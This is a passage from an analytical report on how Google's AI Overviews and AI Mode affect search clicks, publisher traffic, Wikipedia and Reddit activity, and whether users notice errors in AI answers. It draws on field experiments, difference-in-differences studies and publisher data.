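| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Clicks per search** | | |
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
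| **Share of searches with no click** | | |
| Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | 50% | 47% |
| All searches | 60% | 50% |

For searches that trigger an overview, the click rate is 0.38 when the overview is shown and 0.61 when it is hidden, a difference of 0.23. Showing the overview therefore cuts clicks by 38% (0.23/0.61), while hiding it raises them by 61% (0.23/0.38). Some secondary accounts mix up these percentages and report that hiding overviews raised clicks by about 40%.

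The placebo check found a gap of 0.03 clicks, which could be due to chance. Even if the people whose overviews were hidden did tend to click slightly more, subtracting that gap would still leave a fall in clicks of about a third.

Across all searches, clicks were about 19% lower with overviews. This drop is smaller than the one for searches with an overview because more than half of searches had no overview to hide. The 19% figure better reflects the effect on a person's searching as a whole, and it will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

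Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, using 68,089 searches. PPC Land reports that in the new version, clicks per search fell from 0.62 without an overview to 0.37 with one, a drop of 39.8%. The share of searches with no click rose from 54% without an overview to 73% with one, a relative increase of 34.5% based on the unrounded figures.

The revised figures suggest that overviews led more people to open no pages. Without the overview, 46 of every 100 searches led to a click, and those 46 produced 62 clicks, or about 1.35 each. With the overview, 27 of every 100 searches produced 37 clicks, or about 1.37 each. People who clicked when there was an overview opened about as many pages as those who clicked without one, although they may have been doing different kinds of searches.

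In Seufert's interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal and Sen said that about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment. The researchers also swapped the groups, so that people whose overviews had been hidden now saw them and the others did not. Clicks were again higher when overviews were hidden.

All of this is strong evidence that overviews reduce clicks among desktop users like the participants, whose average age was about 38. Radsch suspects the effect is larger on phones, but the experiment had no phone users.

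### Lost clicks and lost checks

A 40% fall in clicks doesn't mean a 40% fall in checking. Without an overview, a cook who wants to clean a pizza stone usually opens a page to get an answer. If the cook reads only that page and follows it, the cook hasn't checked the answer. With an overview, the cook already has an answer, so opening the same page could be a check.

In the experiment, people opened an outside page from the results in 27% of searches with an overview, so they used those links to verify the answer in at most 27% of those searches. The true share is probably lower, since people also click for other reasons. These figures leave out anyone who checked the answer by reading the previews. The preregistration lists scroll depth and time on the results page among the main outcomes, which might have helped show how often people did this, but the April draft didn't report them.

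Few clicks went to the sources cited in the overview. Agarwal and Sen put these at about 8% of all clicks, and Radsch puts them at 7% of clicks on searches with an overview. Both figures amount to roughly three clicks per 100 overviews. This is higher than Pew's 1%, but the extension could record clicks on any cited source, while Pew's figure is a share of page visits.

Clicks elsewhere on the page didn't make up for the lost visits. People clicked on advertisements about 0.02 times per search with or without the AI overview. They clicked on other parts of Google, such as the image tab or suggested searches, 0.12 times per search with the overview and 0.10 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

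### Which results lost clicks

For searches with the overview at the top of the page, the April draft gives the number of clicks on each organic result:

| Organic result | Clicks per 100 searches, overview shown | Clicks per 100 searches, overview hidden | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 23 | 48% |
| Second | 4 | 9 | 56% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 60% |

Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews mainly displace the most prominent results. The first result lost the most clicks, but it also started with the most. The second and third lost at least as large a share of their clicks, though these shares are approximate because of rounding. This pattern is close to what the cascade model predicts if some people stop at the overview.

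The first result still got 12 clicks per 100 searches when it appeared below an AI overview, while the fourth got about 3 even with the overview hidden. Allawati and colleagues' eye-tracking comparison might suggest a larger drop in clicks on the first result, to the level of the fourth or fifth.

In the revised paper, hiding the overview added an average of 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information. These searches made up 71% of the sample. The researchers found no clear effect on searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something, but they had fewer of these searches, so the estimates were less precise.

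### Overviews lower on the page

Google usually placed the overview above everything else on the page. In those cases, people made 0.32 clicks per search when the overview was shown and 0.60 when it was hidden. When Google placed the overview lower down, they made 0.68 clicks when it was shown and 0.69 when it was hidden, so hiding it made almost no difference.

Moving every overview down the page might not restore the lost clicks. Google chose where to put each overview, and it probably chose differently for different queries. Someone who types the name of a shop, for example, may get the shop's website first and an overview underneath, and they will click on the shop wherever the overview is.

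The experiment gives some evidence that the queries did differ. With the overview hidden, the first result got 31 clicks per 100 searches where Google had placed the overview lower down, compared with 23 where Google had placed it at the top. People couldn't see the overview, so its position can't explain the gap. They were apparently more likely to want the first result on searches where Google put the overview lower.

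Agarwal and Sen acknowledge this problem. Their randomisation shows that hiding an overview raises clicks on queries where Google places it at the top, but not on queries where Google places it lower. It doesn't show how much of that difference comes from position.

### Whether the lost visits were short ones

Agarwal and Sen tested Google's claim that overviews mainly remove quick "bounce clicks". They measured how often people returned to Google with the back button after a click, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else on the page, and how long they stayed. None of the three measures differed meaningfully between people who saw overviews and people who didn't.

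An example shows why this counts against Google's claim. Suppose that 20% of clicks are short visits when overviews are present. By the revised figures, hiding the overview raises clicks per 100 searches from 37 to 62. If all 25 extra clicks were short visits, the share of short visits would rise from 20% to about 52%, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. If only 30% of the extra clicks were short visits, the share would rise to about 24%, which they might have missed. The experiment therefore rules out the claim that overviews remove almost only short visits, but a milder version could still be true.

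Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't observe.

If many of the lost visits were of ordinary length, overviews could be replacing visits in which people would have read a source properly and noticed a warning or exception the overview left out.

### How often people searched and how satisfied they were

Participants who saw overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks. Those whose overviews were hidden made about 5 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and Sen interpret this as no change in search frequency, but the margin of error is about 17 searches either way. The 10% increase that Google reports for queries with overviews would mean about four more searches for the average participant, which the experiment was too small to detect.

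Even if Google is right, 10% more searches with 40% fewer clicks on each would still leave about a third fewer clicks in total. In the April data, people whose overviews were hidden made about 24 clicks on these searches over the two weeks, compared with 16 for people who saw them.

At the end of the two weeks, over 90% of the participants still active answered a survey. People in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it each at about 4 out of 5. Hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to any of these ratings.

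This counts against the view that a good answer makes the visit unnecessary. If overviews saved people much effort, those who lost them should have found searching harder. Agarwal's explanation in the interview was that people use the overview because they see it first, and are just as happy to open links when it isn't there.

However, the survey could have missed a small benefit. Agarwal pointed out that people answered from memory and may not recall saving a few seconds on a search ten days earlier. The ratings also don't measure who got more answers right.

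### Age, comfort with AI and stated trust

Agarwal and Sen also compared how many clicks per search an overview removed for different groups, using participants' ages and the ratings they gave before the experiment:

| Characteristic | Lower group | Higher group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (up to 37, over 37) | 0.18 | 0.32 | Statistically significant |
| Comfort with AI tools (below 4, 4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.28 | Statistically significant |
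| Trust in AI information (below 4, 4 or 5) | 0.19 | 0.27 | Could be chance |

Men and women lost similar numbers of clicks, as did white participants and others.

People over 37 clicked almost as often as younger people when overviews were visible, and more often when they were hidden. The researchers suggest that older people rely more on the overview, but older people may just be keener to open pages when Google gives them no answer.

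The pattern is reversed for comfort with AI. People who were comfortable with AI tools clicked about as often as others when overviews were hidden, but less often when overviews were visible. This fits the idea that they get more out of an AI answer or accept it more readily. Neither result is certain, since the researchers tested five characteristics and the preregistration doesn't mention comfort.

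By the paper's figures, an AI overview reduced clicks by roughly 30% among participants who rated their trust in AI information 3 or less, compared with about 45% among those who rated it 4 or 5. Distrust may have weakened the effect, but it didn't come close to removing it. The lower group did include people who gave a 3, which is hardly distrust. Still, if people with doubts about AI usually opened a source to check it, their clicks should have fallen less than this.

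Hiding the overviews changed how often people clicked by more than half but barely affected their stated trust in AI-generated information. After two weeks, average trust was 3.3 among people who saw overviews and 3.2 among people who didn't.

### People sent to AI Mode

Participants sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. They clicked nothing in 70% of their searches, compared with 60%. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. Someone who asked about cleaning a pizza stone and then about buying one would count as making one search, so clicks per question were lower than 0.36.

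Many people disliked AI Mode enough to uninstall the extension or install a different one that forced Google to show plain web results. The researchers counted both groups as leaving the experiment. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable without links than those who left, so the low click rate may not hold for everyone. Agarwal and Sen therefore call the AI Mode results exploratory.

Even the people who stayed rated satisfaction and information quality more than a point lower than people using Google as usual did, and ease of finding information 0.87 points lower. The ratings would probably have been worse if the dropouts had been included. The low scores also show that the survey could detect a large change in experience, which makes it more likely that any benefit from ordinary overviews was small.

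Stephanie Wang and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a second preregistered field experiment with 1,100 participants. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of all searches with a click by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

Their results for AI Mode differ more. Wang and colleagues found that giving people only AI Mode cut the click rate by 18.8 points, almost twice the 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's data. Dobler (2026) notes in *Studie* that this condition lasted one week. The two teams may have defined a search differently, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each study. Participants in the second experiment complained that AI Mode showed too few sources and made it hard to reach particular websites, and their use of rival search engines rose by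 11.2 points.

Wang and colleagues also found that AI Mode lowered people's trust in the information they got from Google. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people sent to AI Mode rated their trust in AI-generated information in general at 3.2 on average, almost the same as everyone else. People may have lost trust in a version of Google they disliked without changing their minds about AI.

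## What publisher traffic data show

The two experiments that removed AI answers covered about 2,000 people in total. Publishers have records of far more visits. Some of those records begin well before AI Overviews, but they include only people who reached the publishers' sites.

### What a website owner can see

An *impression* is one appearance of a link on a results page, and a *referral* is a visit that comes through a link on another site. Suppose the link to a baking site's page about cleaning pizza stones gets 10,000 impressions and 300 clicks in one month, a click-through rate of 3%. Google then starts showing an AI overview for the query, and monthly clicks drop to 180.

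The owner knows that 120 visitors are missing, but not where they went. Some may have followed the overview, and others may have opened a rival site or asked a chatbot. The owner also can't tell whether any of them would have checked anything.

Click-through rates and visits don't always move together, as these invented figures for the same page show:

| What changes | Impressions | Click-through rate | Visits from search |
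|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting month) | 10,000 | 3.0% | 300 |
| Overviews reduce clicks, but people search 20% more | 12,000 | 2.7% | 324 |
| Some people switch to chatbots | 8,000 | 3.0% | 240 |
| Overviews cite the page in searches where it used to rank too low for anyone to see | 15,000 | 2.2% | 325 |

A site's total visits can differ again, because they include people who type in its address or follow a link from a friend.

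Marketing firms often use click-through rates to measure the damage from AI Overviews, but these rates can also change for other reasons. Seer Interactive, an agency that sells search advice, found that organic links had a click-through rate of 1.62% on queries without an overview and 0.61% on queries with one, which is over 60% lower. The rate on queries without an overview had itself fallen by 41% in the year to September 2025, from about 2.7%. Overviews can't directly reduce clicks on pages where they don't appear, so something else must have changed. One possibility is that overviews had spread to many of the queries that used to get the most clicks, so the queries still without one were those that tended to get fewer.

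### Wikipedia before and after the rollout

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. Google launched AI Overviews for US users in May 2024 but didn't start bringing them to EU countries until March 2025. If English articles lost more search visits than the German and French versions between those dates, overviews could explain the difference. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Comparing only English articles before and after the launch would not separate the effect of overviews from other changes in 2024.

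Suppose the English article on pizza gets 1,000 visits a month from search engines before the launch and 900 afterwards, while the German article goes from 200 to 190. The German article kept 95% of its visits, so without overviews the English one should have kept about 950. It got 900, which is 5.3% fewer. As a formula:

effect = (English after ÷ English before) ÷ (German after ÷ German before) − 1

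The October 2026 version of the study covers 499,927 articles in English and German, and 530,873 in English and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. AI Overviews reduced search visits to the English articles by an estimated 5.45% relative to the German articles and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The uncertainty ranges are roughly 3% to 8% for the German comparison and 2% to 7% for the French, but they may be too narrow because the data cover only 13 months.

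The effect on people who saw an overview was probably much larger. English Wikipedia has readers worldwide, many of whom had no AI Overviews for part or all of 2024, and in the United States Google showed overviews on only some searches. In Agarwal and Sen's later experiment, an overview cut clicks by about 40%. If Wikipedia lost clicks at the same rate, a 5% fall would mean that about one in eight of its English search visits used to come from searches that now had an overview.

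The estimate depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without AI Overviews, visits to the English articles would have changed by the same percentage as visits to the others. Nobody can observe that directly, so the researchers looked at the five months before the launch. They found no steady drift between visits to the English articles and visits to the others, and no significant fall when they repeated the analysis with March 2024 as a made-up launch date.

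The gap between the languages did change from month to month before the launch, though, sometimes by more than chance would explain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore tested how much unexplained change their result could withstand. The fall remained distinguishable from zero as long as the gap changed in any later month by no more than 40% (for German) or 35% (for French) of its largest monthly change before the launch. They consider this robust because such changes could add up over eight months. But if the later monthly changes could be as large as the largest one before the launch, the data would no longer rule out zero effect.

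The choice of comparison language also matters. The researchers compared 315,054 English articles with their Japanese versions up to July 2024, just before Google launched overviews in Japan. Average monthly search visits fell from 5,836 to 4,947 for the English articles and rose from 926 to 941 for the Japanese ones. Putting those raw averages into the formula gives a fall of about 16.5%, three times the main estimate. Overviews reached more English-speaking readers after July, so their effect should have grown rather than shrunk. A likelier explanation is seasonal differences, such as many American students starting their summer break in May or June while Japanese schools stay open until late July.

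An earlier version of the study put the fall at about 15%, a figure that Xu and colleagues quote. It compared daily page views from all sources for 52,262 English articles with those for their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese counterparts. It measured the loss in numbers of views, which can mislead when one language gets far more views than another. If an English article drops from 1,000 views to 900 and its Hindi counterpart from 50 to 45, both have lost 10%, but the English article has lost 95 more views, which looks like an effect of 9.5%. When the researchers compared percentages in the same data, they estimated a fall of only 3.5%.

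The study's breakdown by topic comes from that earlier version. Articles on culture lost 19.6%, geography 16.6%, history and society 9.9%, and science and technology 7.4%. The sizes are unreliable for the same reason as the 15%. To explain the order, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that a short summary often answers a question about a celebrity, while people with a scientific question may still click for nuance, context or verification. That would fit the view that people check selectively. However, page views don't show why people came, and interest in films and celebrities also rises and falls differently across countries.

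### More comments on Reddit

Activity did not fall on every site that AI Overviews draw on. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) applied the same method to Reddit, which is made up of discussion communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its organic results but doesn't allow AI Overviews to cite them, so the study used them as the comparison group. The data cover 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google brought overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in general-audience communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones.

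The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in communities about facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can replace a fact but not a discussion, so people who see a summary go on to read the discussion. After Google launched the conversational AI Mode, the experience-based communities no longer had an advantage in comments.

Comments are a poor substitute for visits, because people can read a thread without commenting. Comment activity in the two kinds of community could also have diverged for other reasons. The US presidential election in November 2024, for example, would have brought more comments to political communities than to adult ones. Still, the result suggests that AI overviews may not affect every website the way they affect Wikipedia. A cook who reads an overview about pizza stones and then opens a Reddit thread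 where ten people describe cracking theirs has found a useful second source, whether or not they were looking for one.

### Publishers' own figures

Most publishers have no comparison group and report changes from one year to the next. The largest collection of figures comes from Chartbeat, which sells traffic-measuring software to publishers. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) used Chartbeat's records to track visits from Google's organic results. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported a later update.

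Digital Content Next, a US trade association of news and entertainment companies, surveyed its members in 2025. Its chief executive presented the results in an article attacking Google (Kint, 2025, in *Facts*). The same year, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced a fall in human traffic (Cyber Daily, *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic*, 2025).

| Source | Sample | Period | Change from a year earlier |
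|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, from Chartbeat | 2,576 publisher sites worldwide | November 2025 | Google search visits down 33% |
| Reuters Institute, from Chartbeat | 797 US publisher sites | November 2025 | Google search visits down 38% |
| Kint | 19 member companies | Eight weeks in May and June 2025 | Median Google search visits down 10% |
| Cyber Daily, from Wikimedia | Human traffic to Wikipedia from all sources | March to August 2025 | Down 8% |
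| Southern, from Chartbeat | Publishers that use Chartbeat | Reported in September 2026 | Google search visits down 40% |

Chartbeat's customers would benefit from evidence that Google is harming them, but its software counts visits automatically, which leaves little room to exaggerate. Digital Content Next has a more direct interest. Kint calls for licensing payments and regulation in the article, and the companies that answered the survey may have been those with losses to report. The sample was also tiny. According to Digiday, it had twelve news companies, with a median fall of 7%, and seven others, with a median fall of 14%, so the second figure is a single company's result. Wikimedia has an interest too, since its volunteers and donors come from its readership.

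None of these figures compares traffic with AI Overviews to traffic without them. AI Overviews launched in the US in May 2024, before nearly all of the earlier periods in the table. The year-on-year changes therefore leave out the effect of the initial launch and include the effects of everything else that changed during the year.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting month. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that visits in the same Chartbeat data had fallen only 21% since May 2023. If visits ended up 21% below May 2023 and 33% below November 2024, then November 2024 must have been about 18% above May 2023, so the one-year fall is measured from an unusually busy month.

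Small sites seem to have lost the most. Over two years, Google referrals fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day and by 47% for sites with up to 100,000, according to Chartbeat figures reported in Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers as Google search traffic drops 60%*. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Cases like this attract attention because they are extreme, so they are weak evidence about the typical site.

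Publishers have also complained to regulators. *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, said Google's AI was hitting its members hard. Many submissions to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) were about data that publishers lack. The European Publishers Council and the Guardian's owner, for example, wanted data comparing how AI features and ordinary search affect traffic. Google replied that publishers could already judge the quality of referrals from its reports and their own records. The CMA disagreed in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

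### Other reasons for the decline

The Reuters Institute says it is "not clear" how much of the fall in search visits is due to AI Overviews. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to top US news sites fell 30%, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the peak was in the month of a presidential election, and August is often a quiet month for news, so some of the decline would have happened regardless of what Google did.

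Chatbots can reduce search visits even when no AI Overview appears. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Padilla and colleagues in which people who took up AI chatbots made about 20% fewer searches. They also cite a study in which questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, long before AI Overviews. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers* describes a study that found no fall in Wikipedia use after ChatGPT appeared, but slower growth in languages where ChatGPT was active. Chatbots also send publishers few visitors. The Reuters Institute reports that Google search sends publishers about 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT does.

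People may also be losing the habit of visiting news sites. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because direct visits and searches for publishers' names had been falling for some time. Someone who stops typing "CNN" into Google reduces CNN's search referrals without seeing an AI overview. But direct visits were growing in Chartbeat's September 2026 update, so this explanation may not hold for all publishers. Fewer visits from social media have also reduced total traffic. The Reuters Institute found that referrals to news sites fell by 43% from Facebook and 46% from X over three years.

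Google also regularly updates its ranking system. When it moves one site down, another moves up, so an update can easily explain a single publisher's loss but not a fall in clicks across the whole web. An update could explain a fall across thousands of publishers if it moved other kinds of site, such as forums and video sites, above news and magazine sites.

According to Briefly's *Wikipedia Reports Traffic Decline as A.I. Changes How Users Seek Information*, the 8% fall in Wikipedia traffic appeared only after Wikimedia improved its detection of bots that imitate people. If the new filter caught more bots in the 2025 data than in the 2024 data, the 8% figure overstates the fall in human visits. Suppose Wikipedia had 100 million apparent human visits in one year and 97 million the next, with 4 million of them by undetected bots in each year. Removing the bot visits from the second year alone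 would leave 93 million, a fall of 7%, although human visits fell by only about 3%.

Growth in searches has the opposite effect and can hide a loss. If people search 10% more and a publisher's search visits fall by 33%, visits per search have fallen by 39%.

AI Overviews are probably a substantial cause of the decline, but a rough comparison with the experiment that hid them suggests they are not the only large one. In that experiment, early in 2026, overviews appeared on 42% of participants' searches and cut clicks across all searches by about 19%. US publishers lost 38% of their Google search visits in the year to November 2025, so an effect of 19% would account for only half of the loss, even if there had been no overviews at the start of that year. The effect may be larger for publishers than for other sites, or on phones than on the desktop computers used in the experiment. But the Reuters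 Institute notes that Google has largely kept overviews off searches about hard news, which should have protected many of the sites in Chartbeat's data.

### Google's reply and the UK's opt-out

VideoWeek (2026) contrasts Chartbeat's figures with Google's claim that AI Overviews haven't reduced the visits it sends to websites. Both could be true if Google is counting clicks to the whole web, as Reid did when she called them "relatively stable". For example, if publishers receive 10% of the clicks Google sends out and lose a third of them, the total falls by only about 3%, which a modest gain for forums, shops and video sites could offset. Google could settle the question by publishing clicks for each type of site, but Chartbeat can't because its records cover only publishers.

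Later in the chart period, overall traffic to publishers also held up better than search traffic. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search supplied 12% of page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, while total traffic held steady. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) warns that a lower share doesn't by itself mean fewer page views from search, since other sources could have grown. But if the total was flat, page views from search must have fallen by about 43%, close to the 40% in Chartbeat's September update.

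On 3 June 2026, the UK's CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search, and forbade it to rank sites lower for opting out. The rule covers publishers from any country, but only for results shown to people in the UK. Google has until about March 2027 to let publishers exclude single pages. It must also credit sources clearly and report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features, though it need not separate the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. MediaCat's *Study* reports that many UK publishers have used the opt-out, and *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will extend the controls worldwide. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for the open web, called the rules a first step because they don't provide a way for publishers to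 get paid.

### Visits and checks

Like clicks, visits set only an upper limit on how often people check an answer by opening a source.

When a site loses visitors, source checking may have risen or fallen, and the owner's traffic records would look the same either way. Suppose 100 people a month used to reach the baking site from Google, 10 of them to confirm advice they had read elsewhere. After the overview appears, 60 people come. If 30 of them come to check what the overview says about soap, checking has tripled even though the site has lost 40% of its visitors. If only 3 do, checking has fallen by 70%.

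The CMA's rules should narrow this gap a little. Google must label referrals so that publishers can tell whether a visitor clicked in an AI feature or elsewhere on the results page. Visitors who clicked in an overview had an AI answer in front of them. But a cook who distrusts the overview and scrolls down to an organic result would arrive with the ordinary label, even though that cook may be more careful than one who clicks in the overview. The label also can't show whether either cook compared the page with the overview or just read whichever seemed easier to follow.

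Traffic totals also count a lost visit to a TV guide the same as one to a hospital's page about drug doses. The Reuters Institute thinks overviews are more likely to have affected publishers of weather forecasts, TV guides and horoscopes, where a mistake usually does the reader little harm.

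## Whether people believe a top answer and catch its errors

Experiments can show what people believe after reading an AI answer and whether they are right to believe it. Researchers choose what the answer says and where it appears, then ask people what they think. Records of clicks and visits can't show either of these things.

### The same summary at the top, in the middle or absent

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly varied the position of an AI summary. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults saw a mock results page about one of four health controversies: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The others also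 saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. An OpenAI model wrote the summaries from the titles and previews of the 12 results, so they added emphasis but no new information.

Participants then rated the practice, such as drinking raw milk, on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise). The researchers averaged these ratings into an attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to do it and how much they supported a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk.

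The table shows the shift towards the summary's side in points, with the same shift in standard deviations in brackets. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary present, compared with none** | | |
| Attitude | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention | 0.15 (0.09)* | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Policy view | 0.06 (0.04)* | 0.34 (0.23) |
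| **Summary at the top, compared with the middle** | | |
| Attitude | 0.15 (0.10)* | 0.26 (0.17) |
| Intention | 0.12 (0.08)* | 0.17 (0.11)* |
| Policy view | −0.03 (−0.02)* | 0.10 (0.07)* |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. That is a modest change, but it came from a paragraph that only repeated half of what was already on the page. The summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

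A summary's position on the page affected attitudes less than whether it appeared at all. The figures for presence average the two positions, which implies that a benefits summary shifted attitudes by roughly 0.45 points at the top of the page and 0.30 in the middle, and a harms summary by roughly 0.53 and 0.27. Moving a summary down the page would therefore weaken its influence without removing it.

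Even this small effect of position is uncertain. If position had no effect, a difference in attitudes this large across both kinds of summary combined would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers tested the effect of position on three outcomes, and a common correction for three tests requires a figure below 1.7%.

The summary's position made little difference to how much people trusted it, how useful they found it, or how willing they were to turn such summaries off. If people took a high position as a sign of quality, they should have trusted the summary more at the top. Xu, Dash and colleagues suggest *anchoring* instead, in which the first thing people read has an outsized influence on their judgement. However, they asked about trust only if participants remembered seeing a summary, and about usefulness only if participants had read it. Roughly 1,200 of the 1,608 people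 whose page had a summary answered the usefulness question, so these ratings leave out many people who overlooked or ignored the summary.

People with little trust in AI were less swayed by an AI summary of a subject's benefits, but a summary of its harms moved attitudes by a similar amount regardless of trust. People who knew little about the subject were also easier to persuade of its benefits.

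People spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, although the summary pages had 100 more words to read. If they read the summary, they probably spent less time on the results.

The main limitation is that participants couldn't open any of the links. They could compare the summary with the previews, but the web addresses were invented, so they couldn't look for a familiar hospital or government site. The experiment therefore measures what people believe only minutes after reading, before they have had a real chance to check. The researchers mention a later study with clickable results, then under review, which could show whether the shift persists when people can open the sources.

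The experiment also doesn't measure mistakes, because the researchers didn't score anyone's opinion as right or wrong. It shows that a one-sided summary changes people's opinions when the page has evidence for both sides. An AI Overview that described both the benefits and the harms would presumably change them less.

### A false overview above working links

In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people each researched one medical question: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (a treatment that stretches the spine) helps with low back pain. Participants typed their own queries into a working search page and could open any result. The researchers scored their answers against Cochrane reviews, according to which only melatonin works.

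One group saw ordinary links. A second group also saw an AI-written overview above the links. The researchers had instructed the model to give the wrong answer whenever a query was about the medical question. A third group had the false overview and a *copilot*, a chat panel that gave advice on judging sources but didn't answer the medical question.

| | Links only | False overview | False overview and copilot |
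|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one page | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Pages opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Pages opened, among everyone | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

The false overview lowered the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 8 to 37 points. People who saw it were about as confident as people who saw only links, so most of those it misled probably didn't realize they were wrong.

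Bink and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups in the number of pages viewed, but their averages cover only the 166 people who opened at least one page. When everyone is included, as in the last row of the table, people with the false overview opened about 30% fewer pages than people with links only.

The copilot group got more answers right than the group with the overview alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Nearly everyone in the copilot group used it, for about three minutes on average, and most did so before searching. Many wanted an answer instead of coaching. One wrote, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

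### How much opening a page helped

Across all three groups, 62% of people who opened a page answered correctly, compared with 40% of people who opened none. The overview lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, but people opening fewer pages can explain less than 5 of those points. The overview reduced the share of people who opened a page by 21 percentage points. Even if opening a page caused the whole 22-point difference in accuracy, that reduction would lower accuracy by only about 4.6 points (0.21 × 22).

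Restoring the lost page visits would therefore not have restored most of the lost accuracy. Some people probably opened pages and still gave the overview's answer. Others might have got the right answer from the previews if they hadn't seen a different one in the overview.

Opening pages may have helped so little because the search results leaned toward saying the treatment worked. About 40% of the previews said only that it worked, and 19% said only that it didn't. People's first clicks after each query leaned further in the same direction, with 56% going to previews that said only yes and 1.8% to previews that said only no. For antioxidants and traction, where the right answer was no, a person who checked the false overview was likely to choose a page that agreed with it.

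Melatonin was different because its false overview described a useful treatment as ineffective. Of the 85 people who researched melatonin, 89% answered correctly, compared with 42% for antioxidants and 33% for traction. About two-thirds of all participants were in groups shown a false overview, so even if all nine wrong answers about melatonin came from those groups, most of the people in them still answered correctly. They may have noticed that the previews disagreed with the overview, or already believed that melatonin works. One participant wrote that most websites said it helped, which was clear without clicking.

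The same would apply to a cook whose overview recommends washing a pizza stone with soap. If the previews underneath warn against soap, the cook has a good chance of noticing the mistake without opening a page. If several popular websites also recommend soap, opening one of them would make the cook more confident in the wrong answer.

These results come from a short paid task with a yes-or-no answer. Participants had no illness of their own to worry about, and someone researching their own bad back might read more. But the task gave participants a question to research and a reason to get it right, which people searching at home out of curiosity may lack.

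*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), a smaller study of a working academic search engine, used summaries without deliberately added errors and found only slightly fewer clicks when they were shown. Its 30 participants opened an average of 3.83 results with AI summaries and 4.67 without. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. When summaries were shown, clicks fell from 5.81 to 3.86 on topics participants already knew but rose from 3.36 to 3.81 on topics the researchers had set. If this pattern is real, people sensibly relied more on summaries they were better able to judge. Participants rated the summaries a little lower for reliability than for usefulness.

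### Who checks a chatbot's answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded how 199 people checked a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, with the chatbot's answer already on the page. Participants could click a button to open ordinary Google results or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

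Over the six questions, 72% of people opened at least one other page, which could count as checking. The researchers also report a figure of 87%, which includes people who only asked the same chatbot another question. That is a weak check, since a chatbot may repeat its own mistake.

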